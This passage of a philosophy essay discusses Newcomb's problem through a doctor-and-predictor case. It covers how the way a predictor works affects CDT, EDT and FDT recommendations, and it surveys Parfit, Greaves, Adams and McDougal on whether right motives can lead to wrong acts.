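In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) thinks philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem because they haven't specified how the predictor works. Neal starts with predictors that someone could build today, which would sort people by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy. A predictor's owners could learn how many people in each group take one box by running trials on people who wrongly believed that its accuracy was already established.

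In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which only 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor expects everyone in the smaller group to take one box, along with about 14 percent of the larger group, chosen at random. It is right about 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. In the doctor's case, one-boxers would save 770 people on average and two-boxers 231, so EDT would still recommend taking one box.

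Neal thinks it is clearly rational to take both boxes from a predictor like this. Its forecast depends on the doctor's height and education, and nothing she now thinks about the boxes can change it. Under FDT she should probably do the same, unless many people in her group reason as she does and their choices shaped the predictor's statistics. Even followers of EDT should take both if they know enough about how the predictor works. Neal discusses a game show whose predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and her own choice gives her no further evidence about it.

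Near-perfect prediction is a different matter. Neal argues that it would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. According to functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and would have the same experiences as the person. The doctor looking at the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real doctor or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation. A follower of CDT then compares:

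Expected gain from taking one box: s × 1,000 lives

Expected gain from taking both: (1 − s) × 1 life

Taking one box is better if s, the doctor's probability of being a simulation, is above 1 in 1,001. If there is one simulation and one real doctor, s is a half, so taking one box has an expected gain of 500 lives, and taking both has an expected gain of half a life. CDT therefore recommends one box, as Neal concludes about the original problem. The argument is more convincing with lives than with money, because a selfish simulation might not care how much money a real person gets, while an impartial doctor cares about the real patients even if she is a simulation. Neal also shows that picking at random may be best if the predictor uses several imperfect simulations.

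A commenter on Schwarz's post, citing David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, had also suggested that the answer depends on which game the agent thinks she is playing. Wolpert and Benford argue that some people take the prediction and the choice to be statistically independent, in which case taking both boxes is clearly better. Neal objects that this removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. In Neal's account, the predictor is skilled in every case, and the right choice depends on how it gets its results.

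Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer however the predictor works. That conclusion depends on two assumptions that two-boxers might reject. Someone who thinks that simulations can't be conscious can be sure that she is the real doctor, and will still take both boxes. It is also unclear that 99 percent accuracy requires a simulation. A careful thinker might change her mind for reasons that no simpler method could foresee, but many people could be more predictable. If a simpler method is accurate enough, a follower of CDT again saves 11 people on average.

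### A theory that tells people not to follow it

Suppose the predictor uses a simpler method, and the doctor hears about it months before the predictor studies her. CDT would recommend that she become a one-boxer, just as it would recommend that the hitchhiker become someone who pays, even though one-boxing and paying are both mistakes under CDT. It seems strange for a correct theory to recommend becoming someone who will make a mistake.

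Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory can require us to become people who don't follow it and still be true. *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?* (Sachs 2004) quotes his definition of the more serious of two kinds of self-defeat, in which a moral theory leads us to believe that we ought to do things that will cause our moral aims to be worse achieved. Taking both boxes doesn't cause the doctor's aim to be worse achieved, because it causes Omar to live and nobody to die. The harm comes from her being the kind of person who takes both, and consequentialists can consistently tell her to become a different kind of person.

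Calculating consequences case by case can also make outcomes worse when there is no predictor. It takes time and invites self-serving mistakes, and Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, adds that it can harm relationships. Someone who visits a friend in hospital only after comparing the visit with volunteering at a soup kitchen may damage the friendship. Greaves concludes that consequentialists should often prefer other ways of making decisions, but that this doesn't show consequentialism is false.

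Parfit's example of blameless wrongdoing is Clare, whom McDougal (2022) also discusses in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*. Clare can either benefit her child or give a stranger a much greater benefit. She benefits her child because she loves him. If parents' love for their children does so much good that it would be wrong for Clare to lose hers, she has the right motives. But an act consequentialist must say that she did the wrong thing, since the stranger would have gained more.

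On this view, neither consequentialism nor the advice to take both boxes is flawed. It is good to be a doctor who would leave Omar's dose behind, even though leaving it behind is wrong. This explains both the 979 lives and the strength of Omar's claim. But anyone who accepts this view must accept that consequentialists running a medical school should train students to do the wrong thing, and that a graduate who saved Omar would be a failure of the training.

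Clare also has an excuse that the doctor lacks. Her love will go on doing good for years, and she can't turn it off for an afternoon and then get it back. The doctor's willingness to leave Omar's dose has done all the good it will do once the predictor has made its forecast. If she could give up that willingness then, Omar would live too, but a good predictor would have foreseen the change.

### Right motives and wrong acts

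Parfit judged both Clare's act and her motives by their consequences. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, defines global consequentialism as the view that assesses acts, rules, motives and everything else this way. Greaves's more exact version also considers a thing's role, meaning what people do with it. The right option for each role is the one with the best consequences in that role, so the best law to pass may not be the best law to campaign for, and the best act to perform may not be the best act to attempt.

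A global consequentialist who follows CDT would then tell the doctor that the right act is to take both boxes, but that the right motive to have when the predictor studies her is a firm intention to take one, and the right rule to teach medical students is also to take one. Greaves noticed in 2016 that verdicts like these could conflict but left open what a person should do when they do. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency, but thinks it may be no better than comparing how good different acts, motives and rules are, without calling any motives or rules "right".

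Some philosophers object to judging motives in this way at all. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee (2019) argues that many ethical judgments are about what there is reason to feel, and that usefulness doesn't settle this. Omar's family might have good reason to resent a doctor who left his dose behind, however many other people her motives had saved. A global consequentialist can call those motives right, but it doesn't follow that the family should admire them.

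The best-known objection comes from Robert Adams, who published *Motive Utilitarianism* in 1976. He doubted that someone who applied the test of utility directly to everything would end up with a morality (quoted in the blog post *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism*, 2020). He thought that the right motives and the right acts in a morality have to fit together in a way that the most useful motives and the most useful acts may not.

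Adams's example is Jack, who is visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time and wants only to see as much as he can. This is the best motive for him to have, because he would enjoy the visit less if he kept wondering how to use his time best. But it leads him to stay late looking at dull corners, when he would do better to leave and find a good hotel. McDougal separates two versions of the objection. The first is that global consequentialism is inconsistent, because if Jack ought to have this motive and ought to leave early, then he ought to do both, and he can't. The second is that a person content to have motives that lead him to act wrongly doesn't take morality seriously.

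McDougal's reply depends on whether motives determine acts. If they don't, Jack can keep his enthusiasm for the cathedral and still leave early. The theory then makes no impossible demand, and he is at fault if he stays. He can also take morality seriously by leaving because it is right, even though he would rather stay.

If motives determine acts, Jack can leave early only if he has a different motive. The philosopher Fred Feldman concluded that Jack can't leave, and that staying therefore can't be wrong. McDougal thinks this excuses too much. On Feldman's view, a cruel person who tortures a lost puppy couldn't have done otherwise, given her motives, so she doesn't act wrongly either.

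McDougal instead says that Jack can leave but would have to give up too much to do so. In one of McDougal's examples, a mother called Deirdre is carrying her daughter while her son begs to be picked up. She can pick him up, but only by first putting her daughter down, which would cause a massive tantrum. Picking up her son is therefore wrong, even though it would make him happy. Leaving the cathedral early is wrong for the same reason, because Jack would first have to give up the motive that makes his visit so enjoyable. On McDougal's view, then, the right act fits the right motive.

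Suppose that Clare would do 20 units more good by helping the stranger than by helping her child, but could do it only by loving her child less, which would do 100 units of harm over the years. Helping the stranger would then make things worse by 80 units overall, so on McDougal's view she was right to help her child. If she could have helped the stranger without loving her child any less, she ought to have done so. Unlike Parfit, McDougal doesn't have to say that Clare's right motives made her do the wrong thing. But critics can object that the harm comes from the change of motive that makes the help possible, not from the help itself. McDougal accepts that consequentialists must then count more than what an act causes.

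This reply doesn't fully resolve the doctor's case. If her motives don't determine what she does, she can intend to take one box and still save Omar at the last moment. But the predictor responds to what it expects her to do, so intentions she won't act on don't help her other patients. If her motives do determine what she does, she can save Omar only by having different motives, and how many lives that would lose depends on whether we ask before or after the forecast. Before the forecast, it would lose 979 lives on average, so the right plan is to leave his dose behind. After the forecast, the other doses are either in the box in every future still open to her or in none of them, so a change of motive can no longer affect them.

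She would still have a reason to leave Omar's dose behind if she might meet another such predictor. If saving him would turn her into a two-boxer for good, she would lose 979 lives on average at the next meeting, so leaving his dose is better if the chance of a next meeting is above 1 in 979. This is also true under CDT, which counts the effects of her act on her character.

If the doctor will never meet another predictor, saving Omar has no downside, and McDougal's approach recommends it. The right act then fits the motives that are best for her to have now, but not the ones that were best before the forecast. A global consequentialist who follows CDT has to accept that the doctor's duty to Omar changes when the forecast is made, even if the doctor doesn't know that this has happened.
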